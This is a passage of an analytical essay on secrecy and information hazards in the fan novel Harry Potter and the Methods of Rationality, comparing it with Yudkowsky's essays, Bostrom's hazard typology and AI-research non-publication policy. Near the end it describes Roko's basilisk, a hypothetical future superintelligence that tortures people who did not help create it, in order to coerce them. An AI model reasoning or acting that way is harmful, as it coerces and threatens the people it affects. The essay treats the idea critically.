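Dumbledore's reason is a prophecy that Harry will have a power unknown to Voldemort. McGonagall doubts that such dreadful words could refer to a patch of glass. Dumbledore half agrees, and admits he had hoped for something that would help him find Voldemort's horcrux. But he thinks prophecies are tricky and that even a small thing may be decisive if the enemy doesn't expect it. In Chapter 122 Harry concludes that the power was having something to protect, so Dumbledore may have misread the prophecy and still been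 right to want to surprise Voldemort.

Harry needs to hide the fact that Partial Transfiguration is possible more than the method. If Voldemort knew that Harry could do it, he could defend himself by taking Harry's wand, without mastering the technique himself. With a lethal pathogen, by contrast, a stranger usually needs the details to do harm.

The distinction affects how reassuring the technique's difficulty should be. Dumbledore guesses that any other wizard would need months of study to learn it, if they could learn it at all, and Harry thinks he is probably right. Harry doubts that even a wizard from a non-magical family who had read about timeless physics would succeed, because they would think of it as a strange theory about distant things and not as the truth about the eraser in front of them. If Dumbledore were worried about imitators, this difficulty would largely reassure him,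 as the Interdict might, but it does nothing to preserve surprise.

One could still argue that Partial Transfiguration deserved secrecy as an information hazard. Harry first imagined using it to get through a wall, so it threatens any vault or prison that relies on walls. Dumbledore and McGonagall consider accidents when they review it, but neither asks what a criminal might do with it. However, wizards in the novel can already kill with a two-word curse, and a new way of breaking into vaults falls well short of mass harm.

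The closing chapters come nearest to treating the technique as dangerous in itself in Chapter 114, when Harry threatens Voldemort with a huge explosion. He has in mind a cubic millimetre of antimatter, which, if it were as dense as water, would weigh a milligram and release about as much energy as 43 tonnes of TNT when it met ordinary matter. That would be terrible for anyone nearby but, as Harry notes, would not threaten the world. He needs Partial Transfiguration only to use a speck of his own wand as the raw material. A wizard who knew about antimatter could presumably make it from a whole grain of sand with ordinary Transfiguration. The danger comes from combining ordinary Transfiguration with scientific knowledge. When Harry worries in Chapter 119 about what people might do with magic, his examples include antimatter, loose quarks and nuclear weapons, none of which depends on changing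 part of an object.

### The graveyard

The secret decides the novel's final battle. Voldemort has regained a body, and Harry stands before him naked, holding only his wand, while thirty-six of Voldemort's followers, the Death Eaters, aim at him. They will fire if he raises the wand or speaks anything but the language of snakes, in which nobody can lie. Yudkowsky ended Chapter 113 there and gave readers sixty hours to find an escape that used only abilities Harry had already shown. If they failed, he would publish a shorter and sadder ending.

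In the solution, Harry keeps Voldemort talking while he works, which he can do because Transfiguration needs no words. The tip of his wand touches only air, which he cannot Transfigure, so he changes a speck of the wand itself and draws it out into spider silk, getting about ten centimetres of thread from each cubic millimetre. He has to loop the thread around every Death Eater's neck. At half a metre each, the loops alone would take eighteen metres, not counting the thread to join them, so he needs the conversation to last.

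Harry then turns the silk into nanotubes and makes the web shrink. He knew from an experiment with diamond rods, also described in Chapter 28, that an object can pull against a load while he Transfigures it into a shorter one. The shrinking web beheads the Death Eaters and cuts off Voldemort's hands. Harry stuns Voldemort and erases most of his memories.

Harry could not have won this way without the nanotubes, which no teacher would have let him make, so his victory depends on the reckless experiment as well as the one that experts checked. Yudkowsky may have planned this scene from the start. *Chapter 1* (2015), in a copy saved a month after the novel ended, opens with a glint of silver in the moonlight, falling black robes and spilt blood. If those lines date from 2010, he had the scene in mind before he wrote Dumbledore's request, and Dumbledore asks for secrecy because the ending requires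 it.

Besides secrecy, Harry needed Voldemort to leave him holding a wand. A reader in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion 41* complained that fans were judging the characters with hindsight, but made an exception for this blunder because the reader believed a few people had pointed it out before the solution appeared. Another reader on LessWrong found the feat hard to believe, since the slightest wind would disturb such a thin thread and Harry had to place it perfectly dozens of times at his first attempt, without moving his wand or showing the effort on his face.

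The battle is weak evidence for the value of surprise, because Yudkowsky decided who would win. It is even weaker evidence about whether to publish a discovery that could harm millions of people.

After the battle, Harry keeps hiding what he did. He roughens the cuts on Voldemort's wrists so that they won't match the cuts on the Death Eaters' necks, and he tells the school that Voldemort killed the Death Eaters. When the head of magical law enforcement mentions how puzzling the deaths are, Harry suggests that she needn't investigate too hard. He no longer has an enemy to surprise, and the secrecy now conceals that he killed the parents of some of his schoolmates.

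### Telling a few people

Dumbledore's arrangement in Chapter 28 lets a few people know about the discovery but keeps it from the public. Two specialists know about it, and Harry may tell anyone besides Hermione only if there is an extremely good reason and they swear secrecy.

Telling nobody would have preserved the surprise at least as well, but Harry would have gone on practising in an empty classroom without wards, and might soon have tried something more dangerous than an eraser. He would also have missed the military value of his discovery, since he has to ask Dumbledore why anyone should hide it.

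Publishing the discovery would have helped everybody else more than keeping it secret. Ordinary Transfiguration wears off, but a sculptor who Transfigured only the waste marble and cleared it away could keep the statue, because the statue itself would never have changed. Other wizards could have tested Harry's explanation, and they might have re-examined other accepted limits after learning that this one was false. But some students would have tried the technique in unused classrooms, and Voldemort would have heard about it.

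Dumbledore expected Voldemort to return, and hardly anyone could have used the technique without months of study, so other wizards lost fairly little from a delay. Telling a few competent people was probably Harry's best choice, but it relies heavily on their judgment. Dumbledore asks for secrecy only "for now", but he never says what would end it. He also judges the risk and sets the level of caution while wanting the advantage for his side. McGonagall supports his request before she knows the reason for it. Hermione, the only person who noticed the danger in the nanotubes, isn't in the room.

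## The other secrets in the story, and what Harry decides at the end

Harry brings Partial Transfiguration to his teachers and lets Dumbledore decide who else should know. That winter he makes a discovery that he won't explain even to Dumbledore.

### The stronger Patronus

Quirrell has persuaded the school to let students practise the Patronus Charm on a caged Dementor. The ordinary charm takes the form of a glowing silver animal. Harry can't cast it, and the Dementor nearly overwhelms him. He then tries his own approach and destroys the creature, which Quirrell says even Merlin failed to do.

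According to the fan-run HPMOR Wiki, Harry had worked out that Dementors are death, and humanity's fear of it, in physical form, and that a happy thought repels them by shielding the caster from that fear. Instead of a happy thought, Harry used his "absolute rejection of death as the natural order", as he tells Quirrell and Dumbledore in *Chapter 46*. He is about to say more when he realises that wizards who learn that the ordinary charm depends on not facing death can't go back to not facing it. He also doubts that most wizards have had the upbringing to destroy a Dementor his way, so they would lose their only defence and gain nothing. He believes that Godric Gryffindor, one of the founders of Hogwarts, knew the secret and told nobody, and that others may have done the same. If so, several wizards have made this discovery independently and kept it secret.

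Dumbledore suspects that Harry is only pretending to be wise. Quirrell takes Harry's side and teaches him how to keep this kind of secret. He advises Harry to tell people that they are not to know, without telling them why, and to compose any hint later, at leisure. The advice is sound, since the reason for keeping a secret is often a clue to the secret itself. But Quirrell is Voldemort, and he tries to get the secret for himself as soon as he and Harry are alone.

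Harry follows the advice when he writes to Hermione. She can't cast the ordinary charm either, so she would lose nothing by learning the secret, and his worry must be that it would spread. He gives her a sealed paper to open only if she ever has to fight Dementors. The hint inside would mean nothing to a reader who doesn't know its subject, so a thief would gain little from it. Hermione, who is terrified of Dementors, puts the paper away, though she badly wants to read it.

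Quirrell knocks out the three Aurors, the wizards' police, who were guarding the cage so that Dumbledore can erase their memories, and Dumbledore wonders aloud how to explain a missing Dementor to the government. This secrecy goes further than the danger required. Only the explanation of the charm can disarm a wizard, whereas the fact that Dementors can die would have been very useful to the government, which lets them feed on the inmates of its prison, Azkaban. In HPMOR's *Chapter 119*, set the following June, Amelia Bones, the head of magical law enforcement, still believes that Dementors will hunt the innocent unless they are given some victims.

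Harry had to keep Voldemort from learning even that partial Transfiguration was possible. The Dementor secret was different, because Harry and Dumbledore could have announced that someone had destroyed a Dementor and refused to say how. The announcement would have set clever wizards puzzling over the method, and some who solved it would have lost the ordinary Patronus Charm, but it's hard to believe that this outweighed several more months of Azkaban.

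A reader on LessWrong suggested that Dumbledore might also have learned the secret safely by storing the memory outside his head, labelling it and then erasing it from his mind. And Harry is less careful than he thinks. In the graveyard he warns Voldemort that Dementors will now hunt him. Voldemort works out from the threat alone that Dementors behave as people expect them to, and calls this a valuable secret.

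### Bloodlines and acorns

Harry promises Draco that he won't reveal what they learned about magical blood without consulting him, which keeps all of wizarding Britain ignorant of it for the sake of one boy. On the evening after Harry destroys the Dementor, two girls in Draco's house lament that Harry will have to marry a "mudblood", the wizards' slur for someone like Hermione. Harry has evidence against the idea behind that word, but his promise prevents him from using it.

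Draco had trusted Harry enough to collect the data, though, and lost a lifelong belief as a result. If Harry had published at once, Draco would have had good reason never to test anything with him again. The promise also binds only Harry, so anyone else who thinks of counting the children of Squib couples can repeat the work in a few weeks.

Harry's discovery about potions matters less, at least in the way he uses it. Quirrell has divided some of the students into three armies for mock battles, and in Chapter 78 Harry's sixteen soldiers face two armies of twenty-eight. He has worked out that a potion can release what went into making its ingredients. Sunlight went into acorns, so he has his soldiers gather acorns and brews a potion that gives off a brilliant light. Keeping the discovery secret helps him surprise the other armies, and they lose only a game.

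The principle could be far more dangerous than its use in the battle. One reader pointed out that an acorn holds only about as much energy as it would give off if burned, while the potion seemed to release as much sunlight as a whole oak absorbs in a year or more. If potions return everything that went into an ingredient's creation, a wizard could make a weapon from an ingredient with a more violent origin, and the reason for secrecy would then be to prevent mass harm.

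### The prophecies Dumbledore destroyed

Dumbledore reveals his greatest secret in two letters that he leaves for Harry, one of which Harry can open only after defeating Voldemort. When Dumbledore was losing the first war, he used a password that no holder of his office had ever spoken and listened to every recorded prophecy. Seers were foretelling the destruction of the world more and more often, and Harry was one of the people who might bring it about. Dumbledore did his best to close off the other possibilities, but he spared Harry because the prophecies about him had a loophole. The seers said that Harry would end the world, but never that he would end life.

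For years afterwards Dumbledore followed instructions he didn't understand. He made sure Voldemort learned of one prophecy, though he feared this would get Harry's parents killed, as it did. He wrote a hint in a textbook belonging to Harry's mother. He crept into a bedroom in Oxford and gave Harry a potion that lengthened his daily cycle by two hours. When Harry was six, Dumbledore smashed a rock on his windowsill, and when he wrote the letter, he still couldn't imagine why.

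Dumbledore also arranged for the prophecies to be destroyed when he was gone, and for nobody to record new ones, because according to one of them Harry must not look at them. He doesn't explain this further in his letter, but Harry guesses at a reason in Chapter 122. Dumbledore could learn from prophecy how to bring a certain kind of person into existence, but perhaps not how that person would save the world. If Harry spent his life obeying cryptic orders, he would never learn to solve a problem that the seers couldn't. If he is right, knowing the prophecies would harm Harry and, through him, everyone else.

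Only destroying the prophecies would reliably keep them from Harry, because Dumbledore was leaving him the Line of Merlin. This stone rod belongs to the Chief Warlock and opens the places where Merlin and his successors sealed things away, so a locked room would not have been enough.

But destroying the records also makes any mistake in reading them permanent. Dumbledore writes that if he has fallen to Voldemort he is glad, because Harry can then never fulfil a prophecy about raising his hand against his mentor, "the one who made you". Dumbledore took this to mean himself, but it fits Quirrell much better, since he taught Harry all year and, as Voldemort, had copied his own mind onto Harry's when Harry was a baby. Dumbledore may have misread other prophecies too, and nobody can check them now. He also knew that the danger was growing because the prophecies of doom were multiplying. Without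 records, nobody will be able to tell whether it is still growing or has passed.

### What Harry tells the others

Harry reads the letters at a meeting in McGonagall's new office with Bones and Alastor Moody, a veteran hunter of dark wizards. The public believes that Hermione somehow destroyed Voldemort, who had brought her back from the dead in the graveyard. Moody puts Dumbledore's wand on the table. It obeys whoever defeated its last master, and it flies into Harry's hand.

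With that part of the story gone, Harry weighs the risks of trusting these people against those of staying silent. He admits that Voldemort is still alive. Voldemort had made too many horcruxes to be killed, so Harry Transfigured him into the emerald on his ring. Moody breaks into a sweat, and within a minute of Harry's admission he says that he and McGonagall will put alarms on the ring. The alarms are there in case Harry ever forgets to maintain the spell, which would be one of the worst accidents he could have.

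Harry is less forthcoming about everything else. When Bones asks what the second letter says, he answers that Dumbledore has confessed to killing Harry's pet rock. Bones, the head of law enforcement, therefore doesn't learn that seers expect Harry to end the world. Harry also lets everyone keep believing that Quirrell was a war hero who died defeating Voldemort. When Bones mentions that one of the dead Death Eaters may have left a ghost, Harry tells her to exorcise it before anyone talks to it.

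Then they settle who will govern. Bones had expected to lead the Wizengamot and is appalled that Dumbledore left the position to an eleven-year-old. At McGonagall's suggestion, Harry makes Bones his regent, but he keeps the right to give her orders and to take the office back. The four of them agree to tell nobody. Harry wants to avoid the letters he would receive if people knew, and to protect Bones's bargaining power. He isn't keeping this secret to prevent a catastrophe, surprise an enemy or protect the people who don't know.

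Harry had hoped the rod would let him get around the Interdict of Merlin. When he picks it up, he finds that the Interdict has no exceptions, even for a sane person who honestly believes the world will end otherwise. This passage comes closest in the novel to confirming why Merlin made the rule. He wanted a world that would last for ages, and he thought any loophole would eventually pass to somebody whose flaws were too subtle for the rod to detect. As an invented example, if each holder has a 99% chance of being trustworthy and serves for fifty years, the chance of at least one bad holder over three thousand years is about 45%. Harry silently calls Merlin an idiot but accepts the lesson for anything he might seal away himself.

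### Sharing the Stone

Harry makes the fiercest attack on secrecy in HPMOR over the Philosopher's Stone. The Stone makes Transfiguration permanent, so a wizard can use it to turn a dying person into a young and healthy one for good. It works once every 234 seconds, or for about 134,000 people a year, which Harry thinks would be enough to stop every wizard, goblin and house-elf from dying. Nicholas Flamel owned the Stone until Voldemort killed him. Harry says that Flamel had "more blood on his hands than a hundred Voldemorts", counting everyone he could have healed and didn't.

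Flamel had a reason to be careful, since Voldemort wanted the Stone and eventually got it. Harry plans to guard the Stone but share its healing, which patients can receive without learning anything dangerous. He wants a hospital just inside the magical defences of Hogwarts, with emergency patients arriving just outside them. Guards bound by magical oaths will protect it, and Moody will design the security with an unlimited budget and as many precautions as he wants. Bones will announce to the world that healing is coming and that healers must keep dying patients alive until it does.

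This works because one closely guarded building can supply healing. The benefits of a discovery that people have to understand before they can use it, such as the stronger Patronus, would be much harder to share. Harry's partial answer to that problem is to let Hermione destroy the Dementors for everyone. He tells Bones that Azkaban is finished, and she realises at once what happened to the Dementor that Dumbledore "lost".

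### The sentence Harry can't say

Harry has three demands for the meeting, about prisoners' records, Azkaban and the hospital. He also means to demand that wizards start healing Muggles on a mass scale and begin an orderly end to the Statute of Secrecy, the law that hides magic from Muggles. But his lips won't move, because before the battle Voldemort made him swear an Unbreakable Vow, a magical oath that leaves him physically unable to risk destroying the world.

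The Vow had already limited what Harry could say in the graveyard. Voldemort offered to spare one of Harry's friends or relatives for each interesting secret. Harry replied that his most valuable secrets would be ideas for destroying the world, but he couldn't reveal them, or even try to think of them in case somebody stole his thoughts. If telling and not telling might each lead to disaster, the Vow required him to consult Hermione.

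In McGonagall's office, Harry sees why it has stopped him. With six billion Muggles thinking about what magic could do, someone would suggest Transfiguring something catastrophic, and someone else would try it. In less than five minutes, he has thought of antimatter, nuclear weapons, black holes, exotic particles called strangelets, and a plague that could breed before the Transfiguration wore off. Even if each of six billion people had only one chance in a billion of setting off the disaster, the chance that none of them would is about a quarter of one per cent.

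The Vow forces Harry to stay silent, and he only later comes to agree with the decision. According to the text, he would have tried to explain the danger away if he had been able to. In Chapter 122 he admits that without the Vow he would have looked for some clever way round the problem, refused to wait a few extra years, and destroyed the world. The scene is a poor model of someone weighing openness against secrecy, because Yudkowsky removed the option of openness before Harry could weigh it. It works better as a picture of a person whose good intentions make him an unreliable judge, since Harry wanted to save lives so much that he couldn't take the risk seriously.

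The Statute reduces the number of people looking for dangerous combinations, but it doesn't keep science away from wizards. Harry himself worries that a single wizard from a Muggle family who knew the names of the quarks could end the world, and such people already exist. Moments earlier, he told McGonagall to consider more advanced courses at Hogwarts, "especially in Muggle studies". He doesn't notice that these courses could add to the danger by teaching more wizards physics.

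Waiting is terrible too, because about fifty million people a year were dying in the early 1990s. The Stone couldn't have saved them, since at 134,000 people a year it would take some 45,000 years to treat six billion. But ordinary healing magic might have saved a great many. If we generously assume it could have saved them all, a three-year delay would mean 150 million deaths, or 2.5% of six billion. Harry should then wait three years if telling the Muggles now would add more than 2.5 percentage points to the chance of killing everyone, and thirty years if it would add more than 25. He thinks disaster is almost certain, so on his own estimate even the thirty-year delay is justified.

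That calculation depends on the delay making the eventual disclosure safe. If wizards do nothing with the time, the delay does harm without reducing the danger. Harry resolves to become wiser, which is a start, but he never names a safeguard that would allow him to tell the Muggles.

### The case for telling people

Harry lives by the maxim that whatever the truth can destroy should be destroyed, which Yudkowsky borrowed from the fantasy writer P. C. Hodgell. It works well for Draco's belief in pure blood, but the truth about the Patronus Charm destroys a defence that people need. The maxim is good advice about which beliefs to hold, but it was not meant to settle who should learn how to make a weapon.

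The story has better arguments for openness, and most of them involve Quirrell. Harry feels doom whenever Quirrell comes near. The feeling was a sign of the magical link between Harry and Voldemort, so by the end Harry counts not telling Dumbledore about it among his worst mistakes. On the walk back from the Dementor's cage, Quirrell asks where Harry would put something nobody must ever find. Harry suggests the Earth's molten core, solid rock, an ocean trench, the stratosphere and outer space, and Quirrell laughs and says there is a pattern in the answers, like a riddle. Voldemort's real name is Tom Riddle, and one of his horcruxes is on a space probe. Dumbledore, who was looking for a horcrux, never hears about the conversation.

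Quirrell later persuades Harry that Bellatrix Black, Voldemort's most devoted follower, is a victim who deserves rescuing, and the two of them secretly break her out of Azkaban. Almost any other adult would have told Harry what she was if he had asked. When the novel ends she is still free, though missing an arm, and Harry is offering 25,000 gold coins towards a reward for her capture. In all these cases, Quirrell needed the secret because it kept Harry from consulting people who knew more than he did.

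Dumbledore's silence helps Quirrell as well. Harry asks McGonagall whether the prophecy about him mentions his family by name, and she says no and begs him to stop. From that answer and a few other facts, he works out that Dumbledore deliberately let Voldemort hear the prophecy. Dumbledore's letter later confirms this. But McGonagall hasn't told Harry that Dumbledore was trying to save the world, and he decides to ask Draco, whose father served Voldemort, what Dumbledore is really like.

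A deception can also long outlast the need for it. Draco grew up believing that Dumbledore had burned his mother alive. Dumbledore had hidden her in Australia without her memories. He wanted Voldemort's followers to think he was ruthless enough to strike at their families, so that they would leave his allies' families alone. The deception may have saved lives during the war, but it continued for about ten years after Voldemort's first defeat. During those years Draco had no mother, and she lived alone in Sydney, feeling that she belonged somewhere else. She returns only because Harry opens a parchment that Dumbledore left.

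Harry learns from this and tells Draco that he killed Draco's father, though silence would have been much easier. He offers either to stay away or to be a friend who no longer manipulates him. Draco can't bring himself to answer.

### Who gets to decide

Readers have objected to the novel's secrecy on behalf of the people kept out of the secret. One LessWrong reader, commenting on a conversation between Harry and Dumbledore about death, had little patience with Dumbledore's sorrows because wizards had kept to themselves benefits that the rest of humanity could only dream of. The ending strengthens that complaint, because four people in an office decide who really governs magical Britain, and one of them decides that six billion others must go on dying of curable diseases. Those six billion can't appeal because they don't know a decision has been made.

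Harry's control of the Stone makes this worse. He says that Hogwarts will become its own country if the Wizengamot tries to tax or regulate it, and that Azkaban will close whatever the Wizengamot thinks. He is also ready to use the power of life and death to win a political argument. His fourth demand would have warned that people who opposed healing the Muggles might be denied the Stone, and only the Vow stops him from saying it.

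The best reply is that putting some questions to a public vote would cause the harm that secrecy is meant to prevent. Wizards couldn't debate whether to reveal that loose quarks might end the world without revealing it. Somebody has to decide in private, and Harry is at least bound by an Unbreakable Vow that sometimes requires him to consult Hermione. He also shares the Stone's healing as widely as he can, which Flamel never did.

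That is a good defence of hiding the list of catastrophes, but it doesn't justify hiding the regency, since knowing who commands the Chief Warlock wouldn't help anyone make antimatter. It also doesn't cover the ghost, whose exorcism protects Harry's reputation and friendships. Once people accept that a few must keep dangerous knowledge to themselves, those few can easily also hide whatever would embarrass them, and outsiders can't tell which secrets are dangerous.

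Harry's treatment of Hermione in Chapter 122 is more promising. He tells her that he is keeping secrets and what she must do before he can share them. She must learn to shield her mind and resist truth potions, and she must swear a Vow like his before she hears the dangerous parts. Her lessons start on Wednesday. Dumbledore gave no such conditions when he asked Harry to hide Partial Transfiguration "for now". But Harry also hides from her, for about another week, that she has a horcrux and can't permanently die. He asks her to choose freely whether to face the Dementors, and she chooses believing that she may lose the life she has just got back.

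| Secret | Who doesn't know | Reason | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the stronger Patronus works | Nearly all wizards | Harm to the knower | Azkaban keeps its Dementors for months |
| Magical blood doesn't dilute | Everyone but Harry and Draco | Promise | The old families' doctrine goes unchallenged |
| Potions release what made their ingredients | The rival student armies | Surprise, though the principle might allow mass harm | A lost game |
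| The prophecies | Harry and all later wizards | Mass harm and harm to the knower | Nobody can correct Dumbledore's mistakes |
| Draco's mother is alive | Draco and his father | Keeping an enemy afraid | A family separated for ten years |
| Harry can overrule the Chief Warlock | All but four people | Political convenience | Nobody can hold him to account |
| Hermione can't permanently die | Hermione | Apparently her state of mind | She makes a choice without the key fact |
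| Magic itself | Six billion Muggles | Mass harm | Deaths that magic could prevent |

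## The dated record: which ideas about secrecy came before the novel

Yudkowsky had been writing about hidden knowledge for nearly two years when he posted the novel's first chapter on 28 February 2010. By then he had also defended secrecy as a way to prevent disaster, and Bostrom had classified the dangers of true information. Any argument that the novel was ahead of its time has to be based on what it added to these ideas.

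### Hiding science to spread it

Yudkowsky's *To Spread Science, Keep It Secret* (2008) starts from the finding in social psychology that people value things more when they seem scarce, and that this is especially true of information. Anyone is allowed to learn physics, so most people assume it can't be worth much. Cults attract followers by guarding teachings that may be gibberish. Yudkowsky imagines another Earth where robed initiates keep the science books in vaults, and where learning about natural selection requires paying $2,000 and sacrificing an ox. People there would be desperate to get in. Fake cults would struggle, because everyone would ask why their founders couldn't match the powers of a senior physicist.

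He adds that he isn't seriously proposing this, "At least, not at the moment", because openness is efficient and medical research needs efficiency. He wants readers to picture the robes and the vaults so that they give science its due. The secrets on this other Earth endanger nobody, and people hide them so that more people will end up learning them, whereas Merlin wanted fewer people to learn powerful magic.

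One commenter pointed out that people give Bibles away, yet the public still values their contents. Another, a practising scientist, objected that research depends on strangers being able to check it, so physicists who shared their work only within a priesthood would soon become bad at physics. Yudkowsky kept the idea. In *Eutopia is Scary*, from January 2009, he asked readers to describe a better future that would shock them, and offered hidden textbooks as an example.

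He also wrote fiction about it. The Bayesian Conspiracy is an imaginary secret society named after a theorem for revising beliefs in light of evidence, and the online collection *The Bayesian Conspiracy* lists five stories about it. According to the Alignment Forum's *Bayesian Conspiracy*, Yudkowsky proposed the society "less than half in jest", on the theory that its trappings would help more people reason well.

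*The Failures of Eld Science* (2008), one of the five, has a better argument for secrecy than the essay does. A teacher asks why the physicists of our era persisted in a mistake about quantum mechanics for more than thirty years. Brennan, a student, answers that they had never practised. They published every solution as soon as they found it, which used up the few truly confusing problems, so a physicist was lucky to work on one in a lifetime. A society that hides its solutions can give every new class the same problems.

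Part of this idea survives in Harry's guess that Dumbledore kept the prophecies from him so that he would learn to solve problems for himself. But wizarding Britain is a discouraging version of the Earth with the vaults. Its magic has declined for centuries despite its living masters, hidden chambers and unreadable books, and the wizard who reaches Slytherin's hidden lore is Voldemort.

### Secrecy to prevent disaster

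Yudkowsky gave a very different reason for secrecy in a 2009 LessWrong discussion about whether to rebuild Eurisko, an early AI program that could revise its own rules for finding new ideas. He asked a supporter of open work whether he would also have published the graphite measurement that the physicist Leo Szilard wanted to keep from Nazi Germany. When someone asked what Yudkowsky would have done, he said he hoped he would have hidden it. He said that before 2001 he would probably have published it, because deep down he still believed that no real harm could come to someone faithfully doing science.

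Another participant assumed that a decent researcher on "friendly AI", the community's name for safe, benevolent AI, would not announce advances in AI publicly. A critic called this priestcraft and was astounded that anyone thought themselves fit to join such a club. The critic also argued that nobody in the history of technology had finished a safety system for something before building an unsafe version of it.

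These forum comments bound nobody, but they are stronger evidence than the 2008 essays against the claim that the novel anticipated the norm, because their subject is AI and the reason for secrecy is mass harm. Both the norm and a strong objection to it were on LessWrong months before the chapters in which Harry goes to Hogwarts were published.

### Bostrom's types and Harry's secrets

The Internet Archive saved a copy of Bostrom's draft on 22 December 2009, about ten weeks before the novel's first chapter appeared. Bostrom published the finished paper in 2011. He classifies hazards in two overlapping ways, by the form the information takes (such as detailed data or a bare idea) and by how the harm comes about (for example, through an enemy). Most of the novel's secrets fit at least one of his categories.

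| Type | What creates the risk | Closest case in the novel |
|---|---|---|
| Data hazard | Specific details, such as a blueprint | A powerful wizard's notes |
| Idea hazard | A general idea, or proof that something can be done | Someone has destroyed a Dementor |
| Attention hazard | Pointing out which known facts are dangerous | Harry's list of things that could end the world |
| Template hazard | A bad example that others copy | Quirrell as Harry's mentor |
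| Enemy hazard | Knowledge that strengthens an enemy | Partial Transfiguration |
| Competitiveness hazard | Knowledge that strengthens a rival, who may mean no harm | The acorn potion |
| Commitment hazard | Knowledge that makes a threat or promise less believable | Draco's mother is alive |
| Knowing-too-much hazard | Knowledge that makes its holder a target | The Aurors whose memories Dumbledore erases |

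On this view, the Interdict defends only against data hazards. It makes a wizard's notes useless, but it doesn't stop anyone from learning that a spell once existed and what it did. Bostrom observes that merely demonstrating a nuclear bomb makes others more likely to succeed in building one. Likewise, a wizard who reads that Merlin's contemporaries could do something knows that it's worth trying.

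The attention hazard explains why Harry worries about facts that are already in Muggle textbooks. Physicists have published plenty about antimatter, and wizards know how to Transfigure things. Bostrom argues that someone who wants to do harm has countless options and doesn't know which are best, so a list of the worst dangers saves him the search. This is a problem for anybody who studies catastrophes, because the better they identify a society's weak points, the more useful their work is to an attacker.

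Harry's reason for hiding the stronger Patronus would hold even if he had no enemies. Bostrom's published paper also covers this kind of danger, under the term "mindset hazard", where information changes a person's basic attitudes for the worse.

The discovery about magical blood is harder to classify. It would hurt families like Draco's, whose standing depends on a false doctrine. But Bostrom says it is sometimes right to harm people, as when the police learn where a criminal is hiding, and he doesn't count such cases as risks except from the criminal's point of view. By that standard, the finding was a hazard only to people who were defending a false doctrine and deserved to lose. The only good reason to keep it secret is Harry's promise to Draco.

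The story fits the types, but this doesn't show that Yudkowsky had read the draft. Armies have long used camouflage and firms have long guarded trade secrets, and a novelist can think of all these motives without a philosopher's help.

### When the scenes appeared

Yudkowsky reached Chapter 63 in about nine months. At an even pace, that is seven chapters a month, which would put Chapter 23 in early June 2010 and Chapter 28 at the end of that month. These estimates could easily be off by several weeks, because he didn't post at an even pace.

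The later chapters are easier to date. Chapter 80, which tells the legend of why Merlin laid the Interdict, came out between 9 September 2011 and 27 March 2012. Chapter 77 was the latest when a reader opened *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread, part 9* (2011) on the first date, and readers had a thread for Chapter 81 by the second.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March to May 2008 | Yudkowsky's essay on hiding science, and the story about Brennan |
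| 2009 | Yudkowsky sides with Szilard in a discussion of AI |
| December 2009 | Bostrom's draft is online |
| 28 February 2010 | First chapter of the novel |
| About June 2010 | Chapter 23 (the Interdict) and Chapter 28 (Partial Transfiguration) |
| July 2010 | Yudkowsky deletes a LessWrong post he thinks is dangerous to read |
| About September 2010 | Chapter 46 (the Patronus secret) |
| September 2011 to March 2012 | Chapter 80 (Merlin's reasons) |
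| By 14 March 2015 | Final chapters, including the one where Harry can't tell the Muggles about magic |
| November 2018 | MIRI announces its policy |

In the chapters from 2010, the main reasons for secrecy are to keep a promise to a friend, to keep an advantage over Voldemort and to protect people from being harmed by what they learn. These chapters also hint at a bigger reason, such as in Harry's view that making self-copying machines would be insane. But the story of Merlin saving the world by restricting knowledge came about two years after the first chapter, and Harry's fear of what six billion Muggles might try came three years after that. These two passages, which most closely resemble the reasoning of AI safety researchers, are among the latest.

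All of them still precede MIRI's announcement. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described the institute as the first prominent research organisation to stop publishing all its findings openly. The novel appeared well before that policy, though the discussion that led to the policy had started long before the novel.

### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted an argument that an otherwise benevolent future superintelligence might torture people who had known it could exist but had not helped to create it. It would do this because the prospect of torture would give such people a reason to help. Someone who had never heard the argument would have nothing to fear. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills with a look.

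Bostrom's draft already described the same kind of danger in a more ordinary case, blackmail. He wrote that blackmail works only on a victim who knows about the threat, so a target is safe until she learns of it. Roko's post was supposed to endanger its readers in the same way, by telling them about a threat.

Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject from the site. He explained on Reddit in 2014 that he hadn't accepted Roko's conclusion, but was shocked that somebody who believed he had found an idea that would harm its readers had immediately put it on the public internet. The complaint is fair, because publishing the idea was a terrible thing to do to people if Roko was right, and they gained little by reading it if he was wrong.

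But the complaint is about posting, and Yudkowsky then had to decide what to do about an idea people had already read. According to *Roko's basilisk*, a wiki entry that is scathing about the affair, the ban lasted more than five years, until too many outsiders knew about the idea for the ban to make sense. The entry attributes the spread to the Streisand effect, in which trying to suppress something draws attention to it. It also notes that LessWrong users often posted silly extrapolations of the site's ideas, which others usually downvoted and ignored. Without the ban, Roko's might well have been ignored too.

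Bostrom's example of suppression backfiring was *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a British intelligence officer. It became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. The draft containing this example had been online for seven months when Yudkowsky deleted the post.

One LessWrong reader complained that the ban had also ended serious discussion there of friendly AI and decision theory, the study of how agents should choose, because the forbidden argument drew on both. Another distrusted asking people to accept censorship based on the censor's reputation, because a dishonest censor would say the same thing as an honest one.

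It's also doubtful that the basilisk was an information hazard. Bostrom's definition covers only true information, and if Roko's argument fails, his post contained nothing true about its readers' future. The post reportedly frightened some of them, but a convincing false claim would have frightened them too.

Chapter 46, where Harry reflects that he could never take back the Patronus secret, probably appeared a couple of months later. The estimated dates allow for the basilisk to have influenced this scene, but nothing in the chapter requires it. Harry's position is also much easier than Yudkowsky's, because Harry can keep his secret by saying nothing, whereas Yudkowsky was trying to take back one that was already out.

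### What the institute said about private research

Outsiders noticed in these years that the Singularity Institute published little, and some suspected that talk of dangerous knowledge was an excuse. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, gave more mundane reasons in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* in late 2011. He said that more people read Yudkowsky's blog posts and Bostrom's preprints than read the journals, that much of the work on a paper comes after acceptance, when the important thinking is over, and that journals impose tedious requirements on authors. The institute could have avoided journals for these reasons and still put everything online.

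Anna Salamon, a researcher at the institute, once described its task as discovering differential equations before anyone who didn't care about friendliness had discovered algebra. This is an argument for privacy, because if the safe design needs a more advanced theory than the unsafe one, each step the institute publishes may also help someone who needs only the simpler theory. One defender of the practice wrote on LessWrong that, as far as they knew, nothing discovered so far was imminently dangerous. They argued that the purpose of secrecy was to build a long-term lead for friendly AI projects over others, and that a group could never build one if it shared everything until its work became dangerous.

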